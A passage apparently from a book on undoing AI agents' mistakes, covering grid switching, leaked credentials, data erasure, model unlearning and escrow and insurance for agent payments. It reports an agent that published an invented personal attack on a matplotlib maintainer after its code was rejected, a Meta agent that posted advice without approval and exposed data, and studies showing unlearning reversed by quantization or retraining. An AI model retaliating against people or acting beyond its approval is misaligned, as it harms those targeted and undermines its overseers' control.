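Select-before-operate protects against selecting the wrong switch and against two controllers moving the same one. It does not check whether the switch should be moved. An agent that has decided to cut power to the wrong district could send both commands correctly within a second. A company could require a person to approve the second command, but other controllers could not use the reserved switch while that person decided, so it would usually be better to get approval before selecting it.

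Moving a switch back may achieve little. The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout of 14 August 2003 described an example in its 2004 final report. A high-voltage line in Ohio, between Star and South Canton, touched a tree three times that afternoon. Each time, the switches at its ends opened and automatically closed again, but the tree was still there, and at 15:41 the line locked out of service.

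Within half an hour, failures were spreading across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. About 50 million people lived in the affected area. Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Closing the switches was not enough to end the blackout, because hundreds of generators had also shut down. Many power stations need outside electricity for their pumps and fans before they can restart. Operators also have to keep supply and demand balanced as they reconnect generators and customers, because an imbalance can shut the system down again.

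Kubernetes can restore a service from its old description because it can create a new pod to replace a failed one. A power grid operator can't replace a damaged transformer this way. If an agent stops a cooling pump and a machine overheats, restarting the pump restores the earlier setting but doesn't repair the damage to the machine. The loss may still be compensable if a spare exists, but an injury to a worker is irreversible.

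An automatic rollback can create a new danger. Suppose an agent disconnects a power line by mistake, and a repair crew sees that the line is dead and begins work on it. A timer that reconnected the line after ten minutes could kill someone. A router's previous configuration is usually safe to restore, but the safe state of physical equipment depends on what people have done since the command. The default after a missed confirmation may therefore have to be "stay off and call an operator", even though that prolongs the outage.

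## Disclosed information: leaked credentials and published text

An agent that publishes something by mistake can usually delete it, but deletion removes only the copies that the publisher controls. Readers still know what the text said, and any copies they saved or forwarded remain.

Partial removal of leaked information also achieves less than partial recovery of money. A fraud victim who gets back 95% of a payment has lost 5%. But if an agent sends a confidential file to 20 people, and each independently has a 95% chance of deleting it when asked, the chance that no copy survives is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Even then, all 20 may have read it. Asking still helps because every deleted copy means fewer future readers. But neither deletion nor a backup can restore secrecy, so under the rules in *Can You Undo It?* a company cannot lower a disclosure's R4 (irreversible) label by keeping a backup.

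### Holding a message and recalling one

Gmail's Undo Send works by delaying the message. When a user presses Send, Gmail holds the email for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings, and displays an Undo button. Pressing the button cancels the sending and reopens the draft. Otherwise, Gmail sends the email when the time runs out, and the button disappears. Until then the email is a staged effect, so if the user cancels it, the recipient never receives it.

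Microsoft's Outlook has a recall command, which tries to remove an email after delivery. It works only when the sender and recipient belong to the same organisation, because the mail system needs access to the recipient's mailbox. The newer cloud version can remove an email even after the recipient has opened it, but by then the recipient may have read, copied or forwarded it.

Undo Send helps a person who notices a wrong address just after pressing the button, but it works poorly for agents because their users are often not watching. If errors take an average of eight hours to detect, as in the earlier payment example, a 30-second window would catch about one in a thousand. The delay also exists only in Gmail's own apps, so a program that sends email through Gmail's API bypasses it. Railway's customers had the same problem when the dashboard delayed a deletion and the API did not.

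A company can hold messages longer by letting the agent write drafts but not send them. A separate program then sends each draft after an hour or after someone approves it.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. It had proposed a change to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh had closed the proposal because the project requires a human to take responsibility for new code and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners.

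The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and wrote a post of about 1,100 words. The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity and, according to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, presented invented details as fact. The agent published it on its own website and linked to it from the closed proposal. The agent's own account, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), says that two hours passed between the proposal and the public dispute, and that the agent "made it a permanent public record". The only deletion it mentions is of a comment with a broken link, which the agent replaced with a working one.

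The agent later apologised in the discussion and in a new post, but it left the attack online. The apology was a compensating action, but it did little for readers who had found only the original post. Shambaugh's reply probably did more. He had recognised the author as an AI agent and, by his own account, had the time and expertise to spend hours drafting it that same day. He believed the reply had worked "for now".

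About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to the agent's website and not to his reply or the full discussion. This is an informal count by the person under attack, but the pattern is plausible because people who read only the agent's website wouldn't see a correction published elsewhere. Shambaugh also worried that an employer's AI system might one day find the attack while checking a job application.

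Shambaugh's rebuttal also spread parts of the attack, because it quoted several passages so that readers could judge them. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces his post, including those passages. Even if the agent had deleted its website, its main accusations would have remained in the rebuttal.

The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the article and admitted the error, but an archived copy remained. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the full text and explain exactly what was wrong with it, because some readers had taken the withdrawal to mean that the underlying story was false. He also asked GitHub, which hosted the agent's account, not to delete it. In both cases he thought a labelled record would serve him better than no record.

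The attack was public for at least the six days before the agent's operator came forward, and nobody had withdrawn it after the apology. The operator remained anonymous, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a human wrote the post while posing as an agent. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator deleted the virtual machine and server that the agent had used. This stopped the agent, but may have destroyed records that could have shown who was responsible.

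A timed hold might not have prevented the attack. The operator said that when the agent reported comments on its work, the usual answer was "you respond, dont ask me". A draft set to post automatically after an hour would probably have gone out unread. A hold that required approval would have stopped the post until the operator acted, but the operator might have approved it without reading it.

### Two hours of exposure at Meta

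A month later, an agent at Meta gave advice that led to a data exposure, though the agent did not publish the data itself. Meta has released no full report, and the most direct account comes from The Information, whose reporter saw internal messages and an incident report. An engineer had asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question from a colleague on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, and the resulting change gave staff access to company and user data they had no permission to see.

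The exposure lasted almost two hours, according to an article from The Verge preserved in the AI Incident Database as *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee who acted on the answer could have avoided the problem by making other checks. That is partly fair, and the answer was labeled as coming from a bot. But it was meant only for the engineer who had asked for it. If the forum had held it as a draft, the engineer could have tested the advice before anyone else saw it. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* adds that Meta's internal report listed further causes, but does not name them.

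Meta withdrew the unauthorised access, but it is harder to say what the employees learned in the meantime. Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled", and Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reports Meta's statement that the data did not leak outside the company. Engadget, citing an unnamed source, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, citing Meta's spokesperson, both report that there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access. Engadget suggests this may have been luck.

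If Meta logged every time someone opened a file, and the logs show that nobody opened these, the information stayed secret. But "no evidence" is a much weaker assurance if the logs are incomplete. Meta has not published how many employees had access, what kinds of data were involved or how it checked.

Meta was still in a better position than Shambaugh to reduce the risk of further copying. It knows who its employees are, controls their work computers and can discipline anyone who misuses what they saw, although it can't make them forget it.

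### Replacing a leaked key

A leaked password or API key is the easiest kind of disclosure to remedy, because it is valuable only while a service accepts it. Once the owner revokes and replaces it, every leaked copy stops working, including copies the owner will never find.

Deleting the key from public view is not enough. Git keeps earlier versions of every file, so a developer who removes a key in a new commit leaves it in the project's history, where anyone can look it up. The order of the repair therefore matters:

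1. Revoke the leaked key, or at least restrict what it can do.
2. Create a new key and give it to the programs that need it.
3. Check the service's logs for anything a stranger did with the old key.
4. Remove the old key from the files and, if practical, from their history.

For a routine change of keys, the second step comes first so that no program stops working. After a leak, a short outage is usually better than leaving the key active, because attackers search for keys automatically. In 2023 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, deliberately exposed Amazon cloud keys in public GitHub projects. It found an attacker who could detect such a key and start using it to mine cryptocurrency within five minutes. A daily check for leaks can therefore be far too slow. The test used decoys on one site, so it doesn't give a typical time for every kind of key, and automated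 searches may well be faster now.

Defenders can also search automatically. GitHub scans public projects for recognisable keys and alerts the companies that issued them, and some of those companies revoke the key without waiting for its owner. This is one of the few kinds of disclosure that others can neutralise before the person responsible notices it.

Many owners leave leaked keys active for years. For its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, the security company GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and 64% in January 2026. Fewer than one in ten of the remaining keys stopped working during that year, and at that rate the number still working would take more than seven years to halve.

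The sample leaves out keys that owners revoked before the first test, so it excludes the most careful owners. It also leaves out keys that GitGuardian could not test. The company says about 46% of critical secrets belong to services that offer no way to check whether a secret still works. Some of the surviving keys may open only empty test accounts. GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing leaked keys, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but retesting the same keys is a sound way to measure how long they keep working.

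GitGuardian blames the delay mostly on organisations that have no workable process for replacing keys. A company may not know who owns a key or which programs will fail without it. Agents could make this worse. GitGuardian counted 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before, and commits written with AI help leaked them at twice the usual rate. AI may not be the cause, because the people and projects that use it may differ in other ways.

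Replacing a leaked key fully remedies the leak only if nobody has used the key first. If someone has already used it to download a customer database, the customers' details remain disclosed.

### Facts that nobody can replace

Other kinds of information are harder to replace than a key but less permanent than a secret that can never be changed. A bank can replace a leaked card number in a few days. Changing a phone number is more trouble, and moving house to escape a leaked address is very expensive. When a medical record leaks, the hospital can replace the patient's record number but not the diagnosis.

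A leaked medical fact can also harm someone for as long as it matters to an employer, an insurer or a relative. Money can make up for some of the results, such as a lost job, but it does not make the fact private again. The harm is hard to limit in advance, because nobody knows who will learn the fact or what they will do with it.

A trade secret is different because its value is mostly commercial. If an agent emails a secret recipe to a competitor, a court may order the competitor not to use it and to pay damages. These remedies can compensate for the loss while only a few identifiable people know the recipe. Once the recipe is common knowledge in the industry, it is no longer a trade secret, and an order against one competitor does not stop the others from using it. Acting quickly therefore matters, even though nobody can reverse the email.

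### ChatGPT conversations in search results

In 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT users create a public link to a conversation and tick a box that made it "discoverable", which allowed search engines to list the page. Users often did this without understanding what they were disclosing. On 30 July, Fast Company reported that a Google search could find almost 4,500 such conversations, some about mental health and other private matters. OpenAI removed the option the next day, called it a short-lived experiment and began working with search engines to remove the results.

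Those steps worked on the copies that OpenAI and the search engines controlled. But within days, 404 Media reported that a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 shared conversations. Henk van Ess, an investigator who writes the newsletter *Digital Digging*, found more than 100,000 in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public library of saved web pages. People could still read them there after they had disappeared from search results.

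Users could disable a shared link themselves by deleting it. But if someone else had already opened the link and continued the conversation in their own account, that person's copy remained.

The users had ticked the box, so OpenAI could say they had agreed to publication, but many probably thought they were sharing a page with one friend. A delay before search engines could list a new page, with a reminder during that time, would have given them a chance to notice that it would be public. Once the archive had saved a page, users had to discover the copy and then ask a different organisation to remove it.

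### The legal duty to tell recipients

Article 17 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased, for example when a company no longer needs the data or had no lawful reason to use it. Two further rules deal with copies held elsewhere.

If the company has disclosed the data to particular recipients, Article 19 requires it to tell each of them about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company must also tell the person who the recipients are if the person asks. If the company has made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform other organisations handling the data that the person wants them to erase links and copies.

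Suppose an agent sends a customer's medical details to three suppliers and also posts them on a company's public help page. If the customer has a right to erasure, the company must delete its own copies and contact the suppliers. It should also at least contact the search engines that listed the page. In the *Proximus* case of 2022, about a Belgian telephone directory, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may have to inform search engines as well as the firms it exchanged the data with. The mistaken disclosure may also be a data breach, which companies must normally report to a regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

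These are duties to inform, and they do not make the company responsible for every copy. A recipient may have its own legal reason to keep the data, and the right to erasure has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal claims and some archives. The GDPR also does not cover people who keep data for purely personal or household purposes, which would usually include a friend who took a screenshot.

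A company can't notify recipients it doesn't know about, so it needs a record of what data its agent sent to which services, stored where the agent can't alter it. The record can't undo the disclosure, but without it the company may have to tell a customer that it doesn't know where their details went.

### Removing data from a trained model

Some of the copies end up in the data used to train AI models. Cankurt (2026) reports in *Secrets Sprawl Statistics 2026* that Truffle Security scanned 7.6 petabytes of public training data on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked. A model may memorise some of them. The owners can make those copies useless by revoking the credentials, but if the model memorised a medical diagnosis from the same dataset, the diagnosis would have to be removed from the model itself.

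A language model doesn't store a fact in a single location, the way a computer stores a file, so a fact is harder to delete. Training gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and each example affects many of the same weights as other examples. Deleting the original document from the training data leaves those weights unchanged.

The reliable solution is to retrain the model without the document, but for a large model this can take months and cost millions of dollars. Developers can reduce the cost by training separate parts of the model on separate portions of the data, so that they need to retrain only one part. They have to arrange this in advance, and the divided model may perform worse.

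Unlearning methods are meant to remove information from a model without retraining it. A typical method adjusts the weights to make the model less likely to produce the unwanted text, and uses a second set of examples to preserve its other abilities. The model may then stop giving the information, but this does not prove that the information is gone from the weights.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning survives quantization, the rounding of a model's weights to save memory. People routinely quantize models to run them on cheaper computers. The researchers took models that had learned particular news articles and books, applied several unlearning methods, and measured how much of the material the models could still produce before and after quantization. With methods designed to preserve the model's other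 abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before quantization and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

The likely explanation is that these methods change each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. If a weight moves from 0.52 to 0.48 and the computer then rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears. Bigger changes survive rounding better but are more likely to harm the model's other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose making large changes only in the parts of the model most closely connected with the unwanted material.

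Further training can also bring knowledge back. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) reversed the effects of leading unlearning methods with as few as 16 steps of additional training. The results may not carry over exactly to a patient's record in a current system, because their tests concerned dangerous biological knowledge and both papers used models much smaller than the leading ones. But they are good reason to doubt a company that offers a model's refusal to answer as proof that the record was erased.

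If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can filter the answers and prevent customers from rounding or retraining the weights. The information may remain in the model, but outsiders will find it harder to extract. If the company has published the weights, anyone can keep the old version, even after the company releases a corrected one.

For an agent that works with customers' records, it is easier to keep the records out of training. The agent can look up a customer's details in a database when it needs them. If the customer asks for erasure, the company can delete the database entry, along with any logs and backups that contain it, without changing the model.

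## Escrow for jobs done by AI agents: the Agentic Risk Standard

Lost money, unlike a leaked diagnosis, can be replaced. Even when a payment is final, someone who agreed in advance to cover the loss can reimburse the user. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to arrange this before an agent starts work. Its Agentic Risk Standard, published in April, combines escrow, collateral and insurance. The standard determines who pays when a job goes wrong, but it does not make agents more reliable.

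### Why a fee can wait and entrusted funds cannot

The standard sorts jobs by what the user has to hand over before seeing the result. If an agent writes a report, the user risks only the fee. Escrow can hold the fee until someone has checked the report, then pay the agent or refund the user.

An agent that changes currency or trades shares needs the user's money to do the job, so these entrusted funds can't stay in escrow until the result is known. The standard keeps the fee in escrow and adds two protections for the entrusted funds. The provider, the business whose agent does the work, can put up collateral that it may lose if the job fails. An insurer, which the paper calls an underwriter, promises to reimburse the user up to a limit. These protections can compensate the user for a loss, but the original money may never be recovered.

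*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for escrow on blockchains, shows what happens without these protections. It describes a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that moves money by fixed rules) that holds a client's payment until an evaluator accepts the work. In one example, a client hires an agent to swap one digital currency for another. The contract holds the fee but forwards the client's capital to the agent at the start. If the agent never delivers, the client can reclaim the fee after a deadline, but the example includes no step that returns the capital. If the agent delivers and the evaluator rejects the job, the swapped currency goes back to the agent.

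### A ten-dollar currency exchange

Hua and colleagues explain their standard with the example of Andy, who wants to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars and has an assistant agent to arrange it.

1. The assistant describes the job, including the account and the deadline, and offers a fee of $0.50. The provider asks for $2. Once they agree, both sign the same terms, and every later step refers to a digital fingerprint of those terms so that neither side can substitute others.
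2. The assistant puts the $2 fee in escrow.
3. The provider asks an insurer to cover the $10. The insurer agrees, for a premium of $0.20 and $1 of collateral.
4. Andy pays the premium. This requires Andy's own signature, so the assistant cannot buy insurance alone.
5. The provider locks up the $1.
6. The assistant signs for the release of the $10, and either Andy or the insurer must sign too. The payment system releases the money only if the amount and destination match the agreement.
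7. The provider's agent exchanges the money at a bank and submits the receipt.
8. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement.

| Verdict | $2 fee | $1 collateral | Andy's $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Goes to the provider | Returns to the provider | Now in Canadian dollars |
| Failure covered by the policy | Returns to Andy | The provider may lose it | Andy can claim the loss, up to the limit |
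| Failure not covered | Returns to Andy | Returns to the provider | No reimbursement |

If Andy hired the provider without an assistant, either Andy's signature or the insurer's would be enough to release the money. So once Andy has paid the premium, the insurer can release the $10 without any further approval from a person. This lets the payment go through while the user is asleep, but the last decision a person makes may be about the price of insurance.

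If the insurer declines, Andy refuses to pay the premium or the provider refuses to put up collateral, the job can go ahead uninsured only if Andy signs to accept the whole risk. Andy pays the premium before the provider decides about the collateral. If the provider then refuses and the job is cancelled, Andy gets the premium back only if the agreement provides for a refund. Under the formal rule for releasing money, the insurance is active once Andy has paid, whether or not the provider has put up collateral, but in the paper's simulation the provider's refusal ends the insurance. Anyone using the standard would need to specify in the agreement which rule applies.

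If the whole $10 disappeared and the policy covered it, Andy would lose only the $0.20 premium. The insurer would pay $9 after taking the collateral, so it would break even if one such job in 45 failed. The fee and premium together come to 22% of the money exchanged, so these figures only illustrate the steps. Other systems have to prove what Andy authorised.

### How the insurer sets its price

The paper includes a simple pricing model, although the standard lets each insurer use its own. Let *p* be the true chance that a job fails. The insurer's check misses a share *fn* of the bad jobs and wrongly flags a share *fp* of the good ones. Its estimate of the risk is

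*p̂* = *p*(1 − *fn*) + (1 − *p*)*fp*

Suppose 1% of jobs fail, the check misses 20% of those, and it raises a false alarm on 10% of the rest. The estimated risk is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 10.7%, more than ten times the true risk. Nearly all of it comes from false alarms, because there are 99 good jobs for every bad one. A check that caught every bad job but had the same false alarm rate would give an estimate of 10.9%.

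For a job with entrusted funds of *M* dollars, the estimate determines the collateral *D* and the premium *Π*:

*σ* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*p̂* − *m*)))

*D* = *σM*

*Π* = *p̂*(1 − *σ*)*M*(1 + *λ*)

The insurer asks for little collateral when the risk looks low and nearly the full amount when it looks high. It asks for half at the midpoint *m*, and *s* sets how sharply the collateral rises around that point. The premium covers the expected loss that the collateral doesn't cover, plus a markup *λ* for costs and profit.

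Take a $1,000 job with *m* = 0.20, *s* = 20 and no markup:

| Estimated risk | Collateral | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | $22 | $9.78 |
| 10.7% (with false alarms) | $135 | $92.59 |

Without insurance, the user's expected loss is $10. A user who knew this might pay $9.78, but few would pay $92.59.

An insurer that knew its check's error rates could avoid the overcharge. In this model, *p̂* is the share of jobs that the check flags, so the insurer could use it to calculate the average risk for a group of similar jobs: (0.107 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.1) = 0.01. The insurer would need good records of how past jobs turned out, which may be easier to get than a perfect check.

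Hua and colleagues themselves call risk modelling the bottleneck. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Chandler Fang, a coauthor whose company T54 hosts the standard's code, calls the paper "the first step". *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on pricing agents' mistakes, finds the same gap in other proposals, which provide ways to settle claims but not the model of losses that an insurance contract needs.

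### What the simulation found and what it assumed

Hua and colleagues tested their rules on 5,000 simulated jobs, without trying to match real failure rates. They assumed that jobs fail 15% of the time on average and that a failure loses all the entrusted funds. The median job involved about $55. Each user judged a provider from an imperfect memory of 100 past results and bought insurance if the expected loss was higher than the premium.

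When the insurer estimated every risk perfectly and added no markup, users insured 44.6% of jobs, and their losses fell by 61%. With a 100% markup, they insured 12.6% of jobs, and their losses fell by 24%. The insurer lost $1,412 without a markup and made $3,419 with a 10% markup. Its profit was highest, at $9,431, with a 60% markup.

The 61% overstates the benefit to users, because the paper doesn't count premiums as losses. Without a markup, the premiums equal the insurer's expected payouts, so users as a group paid for most of those payouts themselves. Their real savings came from the providers' collateral and from risky jobs that never went ahead. Insurance is still useful to someone who can't afford a sudden loss, but the simulated users were indifferent to risk, so real users might buy more insurance than the simulated ones did.

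In the simulation, an insurer that missed every bad job and raised no false alarms estimated the risk at zero and charged nothing. Users took the free insurance for 82% of jobs, and the insurer ended with a deficit of $67,483. The largest reduction in users' losses, 91%, also came from an insurer that missed many bad jobs. But simulated insurers keep paying claims after they run out of money, which a real insurer could not do.

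Collateral creates a different problem, because providers may refuse to post it. The researchers assumed that providers accept 90% of very small demands but only 10% of demands for the full amount, and that half of users go ahead uninsured after a refusal. Under these assumptions, if an insurer asks for half the entrusted funds, a quarter of jobs go ahead without insurance and another quarter are cancelled.

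Across the collateral rules tested, users insured 10.6% to 30.1% of jobs, and losses fell by 16% to 44%. A moderate rule reduced losses most. Failures fell by 7% to 31% because collateral demands kept some risky jobs from starting, but the paper does not subtract the value of good jobs that the same demands prevented. All of these results depend on how often providers are assumed to refuse to put up collateral, and real providers might refuse much more or less often.

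### How agents pay each other now

Many agents on blockchains pay through x402, a protocol named after the web's "402 Payment Required" message. An agent asks for a service, and the server replies with a price. The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and an intermediary checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two payment routes. A direct payment goes straight to the seller's wallet in one transfer, usually in the digital currency USDC, with no review window for the buyer. An escrowed payment goes to a contract shared by all jobs on a service called the Agent Commerce Protocol. The contract pays the seller, minus fees, if the job succeeds and refunds the buyer if it fails or expires. x402 itself only moves money and doesn't include escrow, so anyone using it with the Agentic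 Risk Standard would need separate software to hold fees and collateral.

The June 2026 study covers ERC-8004, a public register where agents can list themselves and receive reviews. By mid-May it had about 173,000 registrations on three blockchains, but most were placeholders. Only 3% of the registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service.

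On Base, 669 reviews referred to an x402 payment, and 668 of those payments went to the shared escrow contract. But these are only about half a percent of the reviews on Base, and people who paid directly may not have attached any proof, so we can't conclude that nearly all agents use escrow. Escrowed payments are also hard to trace, because the contract pays sellers at addresses that don't match the wallets they list on the register. The study therefore can't be used to judge how well escrow protects buyers.

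Where the researchers could link a wallet on Base to a single agent, the median agent had received only $0.70 in total. The median job in the Agentic Risk Standard's simulation involved almost 80 times as much. The agents' receipts were probably payments for services, so they are weak evidence of how much money people entrust to agents. But a separate insurance policy for each job would make little sense when the sums are this small.

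The reviews are a poor guide to risk. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of them came without evidence of a payment or a task. The researchers flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as coordinated because their wallets were funded from shared sources. Shared funding doesn't prove cheating, but many of these reviewers also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents. Without the flagged reviewers, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no reviews.

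Faking a reputation is also cheap, since a review on Base costs a median of $0.0027. The register accepts almost any number as a score and averages the scores, so one extreme review can move an agent's average to almost any value. Each simulated user in *Quantifying Trust* saw 100 genuine results, whereas a rated agent on Base has an average of 4.3 reviews, most of them suspect, so an insurer could not reliably judge an agent's risk from this register.

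### Who checks the work

The evaluator's verdict determines who gets the fee, what happens to the collateral and whether the user can make a claim. Hua and colleagues let the parties choose the evaluator and the test in their agreement. The agreement can also set a period for disputes, but the standard's list of actions doesn't include an appeal against the verdict.

Even an honest evaluator with a low error rate can be wrong most of the times it rejects a job. If 1% of jobs fail and the evaluator catches them all but also rejects 2% of the good ones, about two-thirds of its rejections are mistakes.

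A dishonest evaluator could do more damage. If it called Andy's successful exchange a failure, Andy could collect $10 from the insurer and the $2 fee while keeping the Canadian dollars. If the provider stole the $10 and the evaluator falsely passed the job, the provider would collect the fee and recover its collateral, and Andy's claim would be blocked. The more money the provider is entrusted with, the more someone could gain by bribing the evaluator, so an evaluator who is safe for a $10 job may not be safe for a $10,000 one.

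*ERC-8183* gives each job one evaluator, whose decision is final and who may be the client. A client who is also the evaluator can receive good work, reject it and take back the payment. The client can also get a refund if the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, however good the work was.

A client who isn't the evaluator cannot pay early, even when satisfied. In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, one reader asked why not, since early payment would be faster in the usual case where nobody disagrees. The question is fair, because letting clients release the money would not let them take it back. Another commenter pointed out that a single verdict doesn't suit an investment job, which has at least two stages, such as opening a position and later closing it.

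*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes relying on technical evidence instead of an evaluator's opinion. The design keeps the payment in escrow until the agent submits proof that it carried out the task, and refunds the user if the proof fails or time runs out. The proof can include a cryptographic record of what a website sent the agent, and a certificate from protected hardware identifying the program that ran. A group of validators checks the website records.

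TessPay's checks become stricter as the value rises. Below $10, it may accept a simple receipt. Between $10 and $1,000, it requires the full proof. Above $1,000, it requires more than one witness or a hardware certificate, and it can add a period for challenging the payment. This period allows real review, but it helps only if someone is monitoring the payments.

Such proof works well for Andy's exchange, since a bank's record can show the amount, the rate and the time. It works less well for a market report, because the record can prove that the agent consulted ten websites and delivered a file, but not that the conclusions were good. Goenka and colleagues acknowledge that pass-or-fail proofs could miss partial failures and poor work. They suggest adding a model that compares the result with the user's request, but this would bring back a fallible evaluator.

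They also present protected hardware as a defence against planted instructions. It can show that nobody altered the agent's program, but an unaltered agent can still read a malicious web page and follow the instructions in it. In their example of an agent that manages investments, the proof controls only the agent's fee, while the user's portfolio is already exposed to the agent's trades.

### Lobstar Wilde's tokens

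In February 2026, the AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gave away 52 million tokens. Fee escrow would not have covered the gift, because there was no seller to pay and no work to check.

The agent's post, which ForkLog reproduces, confirms the mistake that Nik Pash described under the name pashpashpash. The agent wrote that it had tried to send four dollars but had sent its "entire holdings", which it valued at a quarter of a million dollars. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* says instead that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent a thousand times as many. Pash's explanation, a misread balance, is more likely to be right because Pash had the agent's records.

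The Agentic Risk Standard's limit on the release is the part most likely to have helped. If Pash had kept the tokens in a separate account and approved about $300 for each gift, the payment system would have blocked the transfer of 52 million tokens. A spending cap would also have blocked it, without an insurer.

Insurance would have been harder to arrange. A policy written when Pash funded the wallet with $50,000 might have had a limit of $50,000, about 11% of what the tokens were worth at the time of the transfer. The insurer and Pash could also have disagreed about the size of the loss. At the market price, the tokens were worth about eleven times what the recipient got for them, but Pash might have got no more than the recipient by selling them all at once. Under the standard, the insurer pays the smaller of the loss and the limit, but the parties decide how to measure the loss.

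### Insurance and moral hazard

The moral hazard that Chan and colleagues feared from easy rollback applies to insurance too, since users may take less care when someone else pays. In Pash's case, publicity from the mistake had already brought in trading fees, so if an insurer had also paid for the lost tokens, Pash would have made a net gain.

One remedy is a deductible, the part of each loss that the user bears. Suppose checking an agent's instructions costs a user $1 in time and reduces the chance of losing $1,000 from 2% to 1%. An uninsured user saves an expected $10 by checking. A fully insured user saves nothing and may not bother. With a deductible of *d* dollars, checking saves the user an expected 0.01*d* dollars, so any deductible above $100 makes it worthwhile. The Agentic Risk Standard sets a maximum payout but no deductible, although the parties could add one.

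Insurers can also charge careful users less, if they can tell who is careful. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn that past losses are a weak guide because agents change so quickly. They estimate that the length of the tasks an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months. They suggest basing prices partly on direct tests of each agent, as cyber insurers can do with test attacks. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and would benefit from a larger market, but the point about old data is sound, because a provider could earn a low premium with one model and then switch to another.

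Collateral is meant to keep the provider careful, but in Andy's example a dishonest provider could take the $10 and lose only $1 of collateral and the $2 fee. It would be $7 better off than if it had done the job, unless someone could identify and pursue it. Collateral equal to the full $10 would remove most of the temptation, but it would also tie up as much of the provider's money as the user's. The pricing formula makes this worse because it sets the lowest collateral for the providers that look safest, so a thief who can buy a good reputation for a fraction of a cent would put up very little.

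Some companies may already have insurance for agents' mistakes without knowing it. Trout and colleagues report that most of this risk falls under ordinary policies that don't mention AI, and that insurers have begun to exclude it. A company that lets its agents spend money should therefore check whether its policy covers their mistakes.

Many agents can fail together even when users are careful and providers are honest. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty update could cause losses for thousands of users at once. The simulation in *Quantifying Trust* treats failures as independent, and an insurer that set its reserves on that basis could run out of money if many customers filed claims at the same time.

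## Card purchases by AI agents: disputes and refunds

The Agentic Risk Standard requires users, providers and insurers to sign new agreements before a job starts. Card payments already come with a way to get money back without escrow. Banks and card networks built this process mainly for stolen cards and for goods that arrived broken or not at all. It is less clear what should happen when an agent buys the wrong thing with its user's permission.

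Wagner and Mushahwar, who advise companies on payment security, give the example of a user who asks an AI agent to find the best deal on running shoes. The agent compares products, stays within the budget and buys a pair the user would never have chosen.

### From checkout to chargeback

Suppose the shoes cost $100 and the user pays by credit card.

1. The shop asks the user's bank to approve the payment (authorisation). The bank can check the card and look for signs of fraud, but it usually can't see what the user told the agent.
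2. The money reaches the shop, minus fees, usually within a few days (settlement). The shop sends the shoes.
3. The user disputes the charge. If the bank accepts the complaint, it refunds the user and starts a chargeback, which takes the $100 back from the shop through the shop's own bank.
4. The shop accepts the loss or sends evidence that the charge was valid.
5. If the two banks still disagree, the card network decides who pays.

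Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the user's bank pays first, but can pass the loss to the shop unless the shop proves that the user authorised the payment. Mastercard first alerts the shop, which can offer a refund or send evidence before the formal procedure begins, according to ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes* (2026).

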